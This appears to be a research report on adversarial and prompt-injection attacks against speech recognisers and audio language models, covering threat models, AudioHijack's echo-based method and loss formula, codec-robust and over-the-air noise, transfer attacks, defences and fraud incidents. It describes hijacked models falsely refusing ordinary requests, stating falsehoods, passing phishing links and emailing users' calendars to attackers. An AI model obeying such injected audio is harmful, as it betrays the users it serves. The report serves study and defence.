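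A limit on the size of the noise is precise, but choosing its value is as arbitrary as deciding what counts as natural-sounding speech. A vague boundary is manageable when researchers judge a particular attack, since they can play the recordings to people and report how many became suspicious. It is a much bigger problem for a certificate, because no panel of listeners can hear every recording that the certificate covers. A certificate therefore needs a criterion that a program can check, such as a permitted range of speaking rates. Listening tests can then establish how much of that range sounds natural.

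## When does an attacker need to hide the sound?

Hiding a sound makes an attack harder, because masked noise tends to work less well the more strictly its designers keep it below the hearing threshold. An attacker therefore has reason to hide the sound only from people who could spoil the attack. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked what real attackers have to conceal, and from whom. They concluded that most research on defences had assumed a constraint that real attackers rarely face.

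### Five constraints on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier input. They sort attacks by whether the attacker can choose the starting material and by what a person must still see or hear in the result. Most of their examples are images, but each class has a counterpart in audio.

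| Constraint | What the attacker may use | Example in audio |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given recording, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | Altering a recording used as evidence when the other side has a copy to compare |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given recording, changed in any way that keeps its content | Speeding up a pirated song so that a copyright filter misses it |
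| Non-suspicious input | Any sound that a person would accept as genuine | A television advert that also triggers a smart speaker |
| Content-constrained input | Any sound that delivers the required content | An automated sales call that must get its pitch past a spam filter |
| Unconstrained input | Any sound at all | Strange noises played to a voice agent by a caller who is alone with it |

People who listen to the pirated song are on the attacker's side and don't mind that it sounds a little fast, so the attacker can make large, obvious changes.

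The same sound can belong to different classes depending on where it is played. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes commands that a voice system recognises but people hear only as noise. Such a command is an unconstrained input in an empty room, but if someone is sitting next to the device, the attacker needs a noise that the person won't question.

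### Why defences against small changes seldom match a real threat

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input that the model handles correctly and may change it by no more than a fixed amount ε. These rules most closely match the indistinguishable perturbation in the table, the only class for which they could find no compelling real example. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, since they can deny the attack more easily or repeat it for longer. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can usually make a detectable one or start from a different input.

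There is often an easier attack than making a subtle change. Many papers warn that someone could subtly alter a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker can also submit unaltered, ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Some defences against small changes make this easier because they increase the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

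Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacks, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. The defence reduces the total number of errors only if

p × g > (1 − p) × c, or p > c ÷ (c + g)

If a defence lowers a recogniser's accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary calls and raises it by 50 on attacks, it reduces total errors only when attacks make up more than 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 3.8% of calls. In an image experiment that Gilmer and colleagues cite, the threshold for one defence was 7.1%. If a successful attack costs a bank 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold in the first example falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 100 × 50), or about one call in 2,500.

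Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that weren't limited to small changes. They took the strongest known defence against small changes to images of handwritten digits and altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read. The defended model failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within six tries. Similarly, Liao and colleagues found that training Whisper to resist added noise gave it little protection against changes to the features of speech.

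Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He pointed out that the number of errors on ordinary inputs may matter less for security than whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against other models. Errors caused by small, calculated changes often have all three properties. He also defended studying such changes as basic research. The failure to find a realistic case in 2018 doesn't prove that none exists, particularly for audio, which the paper discusses only briefly.

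### Who could hear the attack and stop it?

Gilmer and colleagues' main audio example is an attack on a home voice assistant through a voicemail or a television advert. They note that the attacker needs to hide the command only if someone is present and listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. If the assistant announces that it has unlocked the door, even hiding the command perfectly gains the attacker little.

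An attacker has to hide a sound from anyone who will hear it, could recognise that something is wrong, and could then do something that matters to the attacker. A user attempting a jailbreak has no such listener, so the sound can be a scream, a burst of static or a thousand distorted versions of the same request. The company may run software to detect such inputs, but making a sound inaudible to people doesn't necessarily hide it from software.

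The fraudster who calls Maria's bank is in nearly the same position, since only the agent is listening during the call. The analyst may hear the recording the next day and could still freeze the receiving account or tell the police, so the fraudster has a reason to sound like an ordinary customer, but not to use imperceptible noise. If a staff member joined the call before every payment to a new payee, the fraudster would have to sound ordinary.

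A third party has more reason to hide the sound because the victim is often there. In auditory prompt injection, the attacker's sound reaches the model as part of something the user is playing, recording or discussing. The user knows what the conversation is about and can stop it. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes an early example called NUIT, in which the attacker hides near-ultrasonic commands in a video. When the victim plays the video, the commands take control of a nearby voice assistant.

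Even when the user is present, an attacker may only need to hide the meaning of a command. *Piggybacking on Perception* mixed malicious commands with users' own speech and tested 11 models that could call tools in a simulated environment. On average, the models followed 49% of the malicious commands. They followed 72% of those in a foreign language, which a bystander could hear but might not understand, compared with 82% of ultrasonic commands and only 6% of whispered ones.

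However, the attacks also disrupted users' requests. The models completed 76% of these requests without an attack, 25% with one, and only 17% when the command was in a foreign language. Someone who asks for the weather and doesn't get it may suspect a fault before an attack, but will probably try again or look at the screen. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore has to consider the model's behaviour as well as the sound.

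### AudioHijack

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) describes AudioHijack, the strongest case for hidden attacks. The attacker controls only a piece of audio, such as a meeting recording, an online video or a song, that the user gives to an audio language model. The attacker doesn't know the user's typed or spoken instructions, so the same audio has to work whether the user asks for a summary or a translation.

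AudioHijack alters a recording so that the model begins its reply with words the attacker has chosen. These words describe what the model is about to do, and the model tends to continue as if the user had asked for it. An attacker could instead mix a spoken command into the recording, but the user may hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions.

The program that calculates the altered recording x* minimises a sum of three terms:

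loss = reply loss + α × distance between x* and an echoing copy of the original + β × max(κ − W, 0)

The reply loss falls as the attacker's chosen reply becomes more likely, much like the transcript loss in the attack by Carlini and Wagner. The program averages the reply loss over many sample instructions so that the attack doesn't depend on any single one.

W measures attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word of the reply. The researchers found that when an attack failed on a new instruction, most of the attention had gone to the instruction rather than the recording. The third term therefore adds a penalty whenever the recording's share of attention falls below κ. In tests on the open model Voxtral-Mini, attacks calculated for a single instruction worked on 18% to 65% of new instructions, depending on the goal. Attacks calculated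 for many instructions worked on more than 77%, and the attention term raised their success rate by a further 1 to 14 percentage points.

Some audio language models also replace each short piece of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the entry the same, so the attacker's program can't measure whether the change helped. AudioHijack avoids this problem by using a weighted mixture of entries when it calculates the direction of the next change.

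### Noise in the form of an echo

AudioHijack uses the middle term of the formula to filter the recording in a way that resembles the echo of a room, whereas most attacks add noise to the recording.

An echo consists of delayed, weaker copies of a sound. Suppose a room returns one copy at 30% strength after a delay of d samples. Each new sample is then

y(n) = x(n) + 0.3 × x(n − d)

A real room returns thousands of copies of a sound, and the list of their delays and strengths is called the room's impulse response. AudioHijack starts with a real room's impulse response and adjusts it separately for each fifth of a second of the recording. Its formula penalises adjustments that stray far from natural echo. Because the changes are made from the speech or music itself, they rise and fall with it and don't leave a hiss in the pauses.

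The researchers compared this method with two kinds of added noise on 15 recordings and five models. One kind capped the largest change to any sample, and the other penalized the total energy of the noise. PESQ and STOI apply only to speech.

| Method | Recording | SNR | Mel-cepstral distance | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, capped | Speech | 9.9 dB | 8.4 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| | Other sounds | 12.8 dB | 4.2 | – | – |
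| | Music | 14.7 dB | 5.7 | – | – |
| Added noise, energy penalty | Speech | 22.2 dB | 5.6 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| | Other sounds | 25.3 dB | 3.0 | – | – |
| | Music | 27.2 dB | 3.6 | – | – |
| Echo | Speech | 29.3 dB | 4.2 | 3.16 | 0.92 |
| | Other sounds | 28.6 dB | 2.4 | – | – |
| | Music | 30.1 dB | 2.8 | – | – |

The echo method has the best score in every column, but its scores use a different baseline. The scores for added noise measure the distance from the original recording, while those for the echo method measure the distance from a copy that already has natural echo, so the echo itself doesn't count as a change. The researchers consider this fairer, and it does show that the result is close to ordinary reverberation, but not that it is close to the original. The single echo in the example above would have an SNR of only 20 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 10 dB against the original, even if the attacker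 changed nothing else.

The researchers call the attack imperceptible but did not test it on human listeners. People might well hear the echo, especially in what should be a clean studio recording. They would probably blame it on a badly placed microphone or a bare room, so the attacker may not need to hide it.

AudioHijack therefore falls between hidden noise and natural-sounding speech. Like hidden noise, it is calculated by a program using the model's internals, and the pattern would mean nothing to a person. But it goes unnoticed because listeners accept echo as normal, much as they accept variations in pitch or pace. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, it only needs to be non-suspicious, because the person who uploads a downloaded recording usually has no original to compare it with. So even though a victim is listening, this attack isn't clearly an example of one that requires indistinguishability,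 which Gilmer and colleagues failed to find in 2018.

### How well AudioHijack worked

The main experiment covered 13 open models and five kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link and adopting a strange persona. The researchers tested each attack on 100 instructions that they had not used to calculate it. On average, the attacks caused the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

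SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, and attacks on it succeeded 15% to 42% of the time. Its list of sounds has only 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, so the attacker has fewer ways to steer it. A short list may not be a good defence, because describing sound so coarsely may also make the model less useful.

A separate experiment tested tool misuse in the three models that could call tools. The attack made them search the web, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. The average success rate ranged from 79% for the calendar attack to 96% for one version of the web search. The paper's headline range has the same endpoints, so it depends on only three of the 13 models.

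The calendar attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's chosen words in 89% of trials, but it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which stopped the attack. Nobody had added this check as a defence. A bank could enforce it outside the model by blocking each payment until the customer approves the amount and payee on a separate screen.

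The reply can also give the attack away. If a user learns from the reply that the model is about to email their calendar to a stranger, it hardly matters that the recording sounded normal. Some of the tool attacks avoid this by making the model produce only a software command, which an app might not show to the user. A false refusal is also easy to mistake for an ordinary failure. The researchers measured how well the attack was hidden in the recording but did not measure whether users would notice it from the reply.

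The attack was less effective when it occupied a small part of a long recording. In a test where the goal was to make the small model Gemma-3n claim it couldn't hear the audio, altering 15 seconds worked 97% of the time on a one-minute clip and 58% of the time on a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%. The calculation took between half an hour and two hours on two graphics processors, and the attacker could then reuse the result.

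### From open models to commercial agents

AudioHijack is a white-box attack. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* notes that this restricts it to open models, but that many commercial products use those models. The researchers computed the attack audio on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent it to the corresponding services from Microsoft and Mistral without knowing exactly how those services described tools to the model.

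Tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% on Mistral's. Across all six kinds of misbehaviour, success rates ranged from 53% to 98% on Microsoft's agent and from 52% to 97% on Mistral's. The researchers also sent the Voxtral-Mini attacks to Mistral's larger Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Tool misuse still succeeded 41% of the time, but the success rate for phishing links fell to 14%, probably because every character of a link has to be right.

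These rates somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The researchers sent only audio that had already worked on their own copy of a model, so the figures measure how often a successful attack also works on the services, not how often a new one succeeds. An attacker could do the same filtering, though, and would care mainly about the recordings that passed it. The researchers also sent the audio as digital files rather than playing it through a loudspeaker or sending it over a phone line.

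### Defences against AudioHijack

Most of the defences the researchers tried did little. Adding a warning about hidden instructions, with examples, to the model's prompt reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers also asked the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It almost always missed false refusals, which look like honest answers.

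Two other detectors altered the audio and checked for a large change in the model's output, which can reveal an attack because hidden noise often stops working when it is slightly disturbed. The detector that hid parts of the audio from the model had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. The one that used filtering, resampling and similar distortions had an AUC below 0.6, not much better than guessing, perhaps because these distortions don't remove echo.

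The best detector was a simple classifier trained on the model's attention weights. It exploited the unusual amount of attention that AudioHijack draws to the recording, and it caught 93% of attacks. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were attacks. When the researchers weakened the attack's attention term to avoid detection, these figures fell to 69% and 90%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

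The 98% would also be much lower in everyday use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the normal ones. At that rate, if only one recording in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught. Such a detector could trigger a request for confirmation, but it would be a nuisance if it blocked recordings outright.

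Training the model itself may work better. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on media containing malicious instructions to match the answers an unchanged copy gave when the instructions were blanked out. Almost no attacks succeeded on their benchmark. With attacked audio, a small model trained this way answered 60.1% of questions correctly, within half a percentage point of the original model's score on clean audio. An earlier defence, ARGUS, reached 33.1%.

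This approach suits an instruction that occupies its own part of the recording. AudioHijack alters the same speech or music that the user is asking about, so blanking out the attack would also remove that content. It is an open question whether the training would protect a model against AudioHijack.

### When nobody is listening

Some agents collect audio without anyone hearing it, so the attacker, though still a third party, doesn't need to hide the sound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* gives the example of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw can automatically fetch media from web pages and messages.

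The simplest attack is a voice that reads out an instruction. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested this on two commercial models by converting malicious text into ordinary synthetic speech. The attack succeeded 1.3% of the time on GPT-Audio mini and 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, compared with 27.3% and 50.5% when the same instructions were given as text. The genuine instructions were always typed, which may have helped the models tell them apart from the speech, and that cue is missing when an agent takes all its instructions by voice.

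The attacker can also leave many recordings for an agent to find. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success would rise from 15.8% to 82%, or from 1.3% to 12%. But if one recording fails, similar ones may well fail too.

Models differ greatly in how they handle audible instructions. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) gave five models a typed question together with a recording in which a voice asked a different one. The best model's rate of resisting the voice was more than 90 percentage points higher than the worst model's. No model did best against every attack. GPT-4o's audio model was hardly affected by biased remarks inserted into a recording, but it was among the worst at ignoring a spoken instruction. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to mislead, although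 five models are too few to establish a general rule.

Even when nobody is there to hear it, a calculated signal can be useful because it may compel a model that would ignore a plain voice. The attacker can make the signal as loud as necessary and doesn't need the echo or the limits on noise to hide it. WhisperInject would be just as suitable here as a quieter attack, even though people can probably hear its noise.

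A plain spoken instruction will normally appear in a transcript, where a filter can look for it, so the attacker may have to hide the words from software instead of people. The defender can also ask for confirmation, but that works only if someone is available to answer. If Maria's bank lets its agent process voice messages overnight, the agent could prepare a payment that a message requests, but the bank should hold it until Maria confirms it the next morning.

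## Which attacks survive rooms, phone lines and unfamiliar models?

In most experiments, the attacker's sound goes straight into the model as a digital file. A sound aimed at a working voice agent may first pass through a loudspeaker, a room, a microphone and a phone network, all of which change it. The attacker may also have calculated the sound using a different model from the agent's. Either the distortion or the difference between models can make an attack fail, but recent experiments show that both are less reliable protection than they once seemed.

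### What happens to the sound on the way

A small loudspeaker reproduces low notes weakly and distorts loud sounds, the room adds echo, and the microphone adds errors of its own. Suppose one reflection travels 17 cm further than the direct sound, so that it arrives half a millisecond later at 30% of the direct sound's strength. A 1,000 Hz tone goes through half a cycle in that time, so the reflection partly cancels it and leaves 70% of its strength. A 2,000 Hz tone goes through a full cycle, so the reflection boosts it to 130%. In a real room, this pattern changes when someone moves the phone a few centimetres.

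Many devices then apply noise suppression, which turns down whatever doesn't resemble speech. An ordinary phone line takes 8,000 samples a second. Sampling can capture only frequencies below half its rate, so the line loses everything above 4,000 Hz, although many recognisers can use sound up to 8,000 Hz. Traditional lines also weaken sound below about 300 Hz. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) also lists lost data and unexpected delays as possible problems on a call.

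Finally, most digital audio passes through a lossy codec, a program that shrinks a recording by discarding detail. Opus is common in internet calls, and MP3 and AAC are common in music. These codecs mainly discard masked sound, which is also where psychoacoustic attacks hide their noise.

Speech survives rooms and phone lines much better. Listeners and recognisers identify words from broad features, such as resonances that last for tens of milliseconds, and engineers designed phone networks to carry those features. A calculated noise may instead depend on thousands of tiny changes lining up. Natural-sounding attacks should therefore survive better than hidden noise, and SMACK outperformed two noise attacks at two metres, which fits this prediction.

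However, an attacker who knows roughly what the channel does can prepare for it. Instead of minimising the loss for one clean recording, the attacker's program minimises its average over many simulated channels c:

average over c of loss(c(x + δ), t)

Qin and colleagues used this method for simulated rooms, but it added noise that most listeners could hear.

### Noise that survives compression

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, went further and used a codec to build the attack. EnCodec, a codec made of neural networks, has an encoder E that turns a recording into lists of numbers and a decoder D that turns the numbers back into sound. Their attack, CodecAttack, changes the numbers:

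x* = D(E(x) + δ), where no number in δ is larger than ε

Liao and colleagues attacked speech features in much the same way. CodecAttack is based on the idea that the numbers a codec uses to represent a sound describe the parts that codecs tend to keep.

The program changes the sound over 1,000 rounds, the first 300 without compression. After that, every other round compresses the sound with Opus at a random bitrate between 16 and 128 kilobits per second. Nobody can directly calculate how a small change to the input affects Opus's output, so the program runs the real codec to get the result, then works out the next change as if the codec had changed nothing. One attack takes about eight minutes on a single graphics processor.

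Roh and colleagues tested three settings:

- **A bank's phone agent.** The recordings are 50 routine requests, such as a balance enquiry. The attacker wants the agent to disclose a PIN, confirm a transfer or override a policy.
- **An interview screener.** Candidates describe themselves in ways that make them look underqualified, in 25 English recordings and 24 Mandarin ones. The attacker wants a strong recommendation to advance them.
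- **Music checks.** The attacker wants a model to label 40 clips as made by humans and to report no copyright match for another 45.

An attack counted as a success only if the attacker's exact words appeared in the model's answer. These are the success rates for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Setting | No compression | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 64 kbps | MP3, 64 kbps | AAC, 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
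| Bank agent | 82% | 36% | 76% | 80% | 54% |
| Interview, English | 84% | 48% | 84% | 84% | 80% |
| Interview, Mandarin | 21% | 4% | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Detection of AI music | 95% | 23% | 88% | 73% | 43% |
| Copyright check | 100% | 29% | 93% | 84% | 56% |

The attack also survived MP3 and AAC, which the program never used in its calculations. AAC had the least predictable effect. In the bank setting, it cut the success rate to 2% or less on the other two models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Music attacks survived AAC better, probably because the bass in music masks changes that AAC would otherwise remove.

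Without preparation for compression, the attack on Qwen2-Audio's detection of AI music worked on every uncompressed clip but on none after Opus compression at 32 kbps or less. Preparing the attack for compression raised its success rate at 32 kbps to 60%.

It is less clear how much the EnCodec method itself contributes to survival. Roh and colleagues compared it with ordinary added noise that had the same preparation and the same signal-to-noise ratio, about 5.8 dB. In the bank setting, with Qwen2-Audio as the target, the results were:

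| Compression | CodecAttack | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |

The researchers conclude that the gap comes from how well each kind of change survives compression. But added noise did badly even at 192 kbps, where Opus removes very little. When the bitrate fell from 192 to 32 kbps, CodecAttack kept 57% of its successes and added noise kept 62%, so the proportional losses were about equal. The comparison has no result for added noise on uncompressed audio, which would show whether that attack was already weak before compression. CodecAttack is clearly the stronger attack at a given noise level, but this experiment doesn't establish that it survives compression better.

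It is also easy to hear. At 5.8 dB, the change is about half as strong as the speech. An automatic score suggests that people would still understand the words, but the quality score is only 1.7 on a scale that tops out around 4.6. Roh and colleagues accept this because a codec is likely to remove a change that listeners can't hear. Halving the limit ε raised the quality score to 2.6 but cut the success rate in the bank setting from 82% to 30% on Qwen2.5-Omni.

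The bank experiment did not include a phone call. The closest test used Opus at 16 kbps, which cuts off sound near 4,000 Hz. At that setting, the attack on the bank agent worked 36% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni, 10% on Qwen2-Audio and 2% on Audio Flamingo 3. G.711, the standard codec for ordinary phone lines, might preserve more of the attack because it doesn't discard masked sounds. But at least a third of CodecAttack's energy lies below 400 Hz, and a traditional line would weaken part of that.

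### Noise through a loudspeaker

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether calculated noise still works as an attack when played across a room. They used a white-box attack to make Qwen2-Audio output one of three targets, which were the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" alone, the phrase with a command to delete calendar events, and the phrase with a command to send money. Each attack was a two- or four-second burst of noise without accompanying speech or music. When given to the model as a digital file, the noise produced the exact target every time.

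The researchers then played the noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. The noise failed completely at first. They recalculated it with up to three kinds of random disturbance: time shifts, added background noise and deleted frequency bands.

| Disturbances used in the calculation | Success over the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and background noise | 0% |
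| Time shifts and deleted frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Deleting frequencies probably helped because it stopped the attack from relying on any narrow band that the loudspeaker, room or microphone might weaken. The program did not need a model of the particular room.

The 100% result is less impressive than it looks because it comes from ten answers generated with different random settings, not from ten rooms or ten pairs of devices. The paper doesn't give the distance between the laptop and the phone. Distances in such work can be very short. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), for example, describes recordings made in a soundproof studio with the microphone 30 cm from the loudspeaker. The model also only had to write the target words, not carry out an action such as deleting a calendar or sending money.

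The recorded noise was fragile, too. Every change Sadasivan and colleagues made to the recording's sampling rate stopped the attack, even one of 20%. Noise reduction stopped it only at full strength, but compression with EnCodec stopped it at every setting. The original file, which had not been played through the air, still worked after 20% changes in the sampling rate but failed at 0.6 and 0.4 times the normal rate. A phone line carries 8,000 samples a second, half the normal rate, so this noise would probably not have survived a call.

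An attacker could also prepare for these changes. EnCodec was the best defence in this experiment, and CodecAttack uses the same codec to build its noise. But Roh and colleagues tested it on Opus, MP3 and AAC, not on EnCodec compression, so the defence may still work.

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested noise calculated to disrupt someone else's request. They played it through the air alongside 25 short speech recordings and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is less sure of its transcript. Perplexity averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the calculated noise. Telling the model to ignore background noise reduced the last figure only to 12.

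### The 2023 test of commercial assistants

In both of these experiments, the attackers had a full copy of the model. Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on products whose models were secret. They uploaded recordings to commercial transcription services and also played them through a loudspeaker to five voice assistants, with ten recordings for each attack. These are the numbers that worked:

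| Attack | Google's transcription service | Google Home | Siri | Amazon Echo | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise made for DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SpecPatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devil's Whisper | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden voice commands | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| SMACK | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SpecPatch is a short burst of noise meant to corrupt a live command. Devil's Whisper hides commands in music and is intended for commercial devices. The hidden voice commands are supposed to sound like meaningless noise, but Wang and colleagues found that many remained partly intelligible. Apart from SMACK, the attacks that worked on uploaded files mostly failed when played over the air.

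One cause of the failures was that attacks made for one model often didn't carry over to another. Devil's Whisper did carry over to Google's transcription service, so something else must have stopped it on Google Home. To find out what, the researchers mixed ordinary spoken commands into the same music at the same strength. The devices recognised them all, so the music wasn't drowning out the command. The researchers suspect that the devices' processing removed the calculated noise before it reached the recogniser.

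The assistants also tended not to respond to noisy speech. When the researchers added white noise to genuine wake phrases at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, Google's assistant still responded to 70% of them, Siri to 20% and Bixby to none. FakeBob, an attack on speaker recognition, needed noise about as strong as the speech to work through the air, and that much noise could stop an assistant from detecting the wake phrase. This protects owners from some attacks, but it also means that Siri and Bixby often fail to respond to their owners in noisy rooms.

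Attacks that sounded close to ordinary speech did better. Made-up phrases that resembled the real wake words woke the devices 70% to 100% of the time, although a person nearby might well have mistaken them for the wake words too. High-quality voice clones sometimes got past the voice checks of Siri and Bixby, but at least half of them failed.

Ten recordings per attack is a small sample. An attack that works a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing all ten times. Because the attackers made little effort to adapt to each device, these results are a fair test of reusing published attacks but only weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

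### What has changed since 2023

No published work appears to have repeated this test on current assistants. The closest is *Piggybacking on Perception*, which used distorted, translated and ultrasonic speech rather than calculated noise. From half a metre away, its attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average when the source faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands worked in ten of twelve trials from two to five metres away. A barely audible command made a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant send a link to its owner's location by text message.

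These results confirm that speech-based attacks can work across a room and control a current product. They also suggest that better models can be easier to attack, although in 2023 Wang and colleagues credited better models with much of the assistants' resistance. A model that understands distorted speech better can follow more of its owner's requests, but also more of an attacker's. In the benchmark's digital tests, Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of the malicious commands, compared with 27% for the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite was hardly safer in practice, since it completed only 42% of users' requests even without an attack, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

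Of the 30 attacks on speech recognition that Wang and colleagues listed in 2023, only two could work over a phone connection. One, Kenansville, removes weak parts of the speech instead of adding noise, and can only make the transcript wrong. The other, TAINT, can make the system produce a transcript the attacker chose, over an internet call.

### Attacks on a model the attacker doesn't have

An attack transfers if a sound calculated on one model also works on another. For a company with a secret model, whether attacks transfer may matter more than whether they survive echo or compression. But many secret models are adapted from public ones.

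In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how much secrecy such an adapted model provides. They took four public speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, and trained each further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech. They then calculated noise on the public versions, without querying the adapted ones, and played it to the adapted models as a digital file.

The noise was faint, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, so no sample of it exceeded about 4.5% of the speech's average amplitude. It still raised the adapted models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The average on the public models was about 136%, so the extra training weakened the attack but fell far short of stopping it. Models trained on up to 1,000 additional hours of speech were still vulnerable.

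Training an adapted model to resist noise calculated on the public model it came from helps a lot. The full defence cut the error rate under attack to 27.8%, while errors on clean speech rose only from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knows the defence can calculate the noise on a similar model trained the same way. In the Polish and Portuguese tests, this raised the error rate back to between 37% and 49%.

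All of this noise was untargeted, meaning it was meant only to spoil the transcript. Other untargeted attacks have also transferred between less closely related models. Liao and colleagues calculated changes on Whisper-small that worked on smaller and larger versions of Whisper and on recognisers with a different design. But untargeted attacks don't always transfer. Jin and colleagues found that three earlier attacks each did well on some commercial transcription services and poorly on others.

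Making an unfamiliar model produce particular words is much harder than making it mishear. CodecAttack forced exact sentences on three models, but it did not transfer between any of them without a new calculation. AudioHijack worked on commercial agents that ran the same open models, and less well on one with a different language model. Sadasivan and colleagues' noise still worked when they changed the written instructions given to Qwen2-Audio, but they did not test it on a different model in that experiment. The difference in difficulty makes sense, because almost any wrong transcript can cause confusion, while a command to send £500 to a particular account has to come out right.

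### How much protection is left

If Maria's bank uses an open model, or a lightly adapted one, the phone line offers little protection. The fraudster can download the public model, simulate the line and keep adjusting the noise until it works. The 8,000 Hz sampling rate would make this harder, but experiments have not yet shown by how much. A bank that trained its own model is better protected, at least against noise that must produce a particular command. Noise that only garbles customers' requests could still work.

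Rooms and phone lines cause the most trouble for an attacker who must also keep the noise faint. CodecAttack survived compression, but with a change half as strong as the speech, and Qin and colleagues' noise for simulated rooms was also easy to hear. The faint noise that transferred to adapted recognisers never passed through a room or a codec. An attacker in Maria's living room would need faint noise that survives a loudspeaker, a handset and a phone line, and still works on a model that may be secret.

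The fraudster who calls the bank directly has an easier task, because the noise can be as loud as the phone line and the model can handle. The fraudster's main obstacle is not knowing which model the bank uses.

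## What do real attackers do to voice systems?

Most recorded incidents are simple and involve ordinary speech, cloned voices or deception of customers. A fraudster who calls a bank doesn't need to know which model its phone system uses if talking to it is enough to commit the fraud. Researchers searched a public collection of AI incidents for attacks with calculated inputs, such as adversarial noise, and found none.

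### Broadcasts that set off home speakers

The best-known incidents with home speakers were caused by television broadcasts, not criminals. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a remark about a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, and viewers complained that their Amazon speakers had tried to order one. Three months later, Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with an advert in which an actor asked Google's assistant about the Whopper. Speakers in viewers' homes started reading out the Wikipedia article. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advert.

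A broadcaster doesn't need to know anything about the recogniser. It gets only one try per device, but the same sentence reaches thousands of devices at once. Everyone in the room can hear the sentence, but nobody finds speech from a television suspicious. These incidents were discovered immediately because the owners heard their smart speakers reply.

### Cloned voices and fraud figures

Official fraud totals cover far more than voice systems. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, in 4.06 million cases, or about £315 a case. The total includes both payments made by the criminal and authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the account holder to pay. Of the authorised cases, 66% began online and 17% through phone networks.

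A better speaker verifier would not prevent authorised fraud, because if a criminal persuades Maria to send the money herself, the verifier will correctly recognise her voice. Two companies that sell fraud detection, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, write in a foreword to the same report that attacks using malware and remote access have declined. But scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. The companies conclude that criminals now exploit people's behaviour more than technical flaws.

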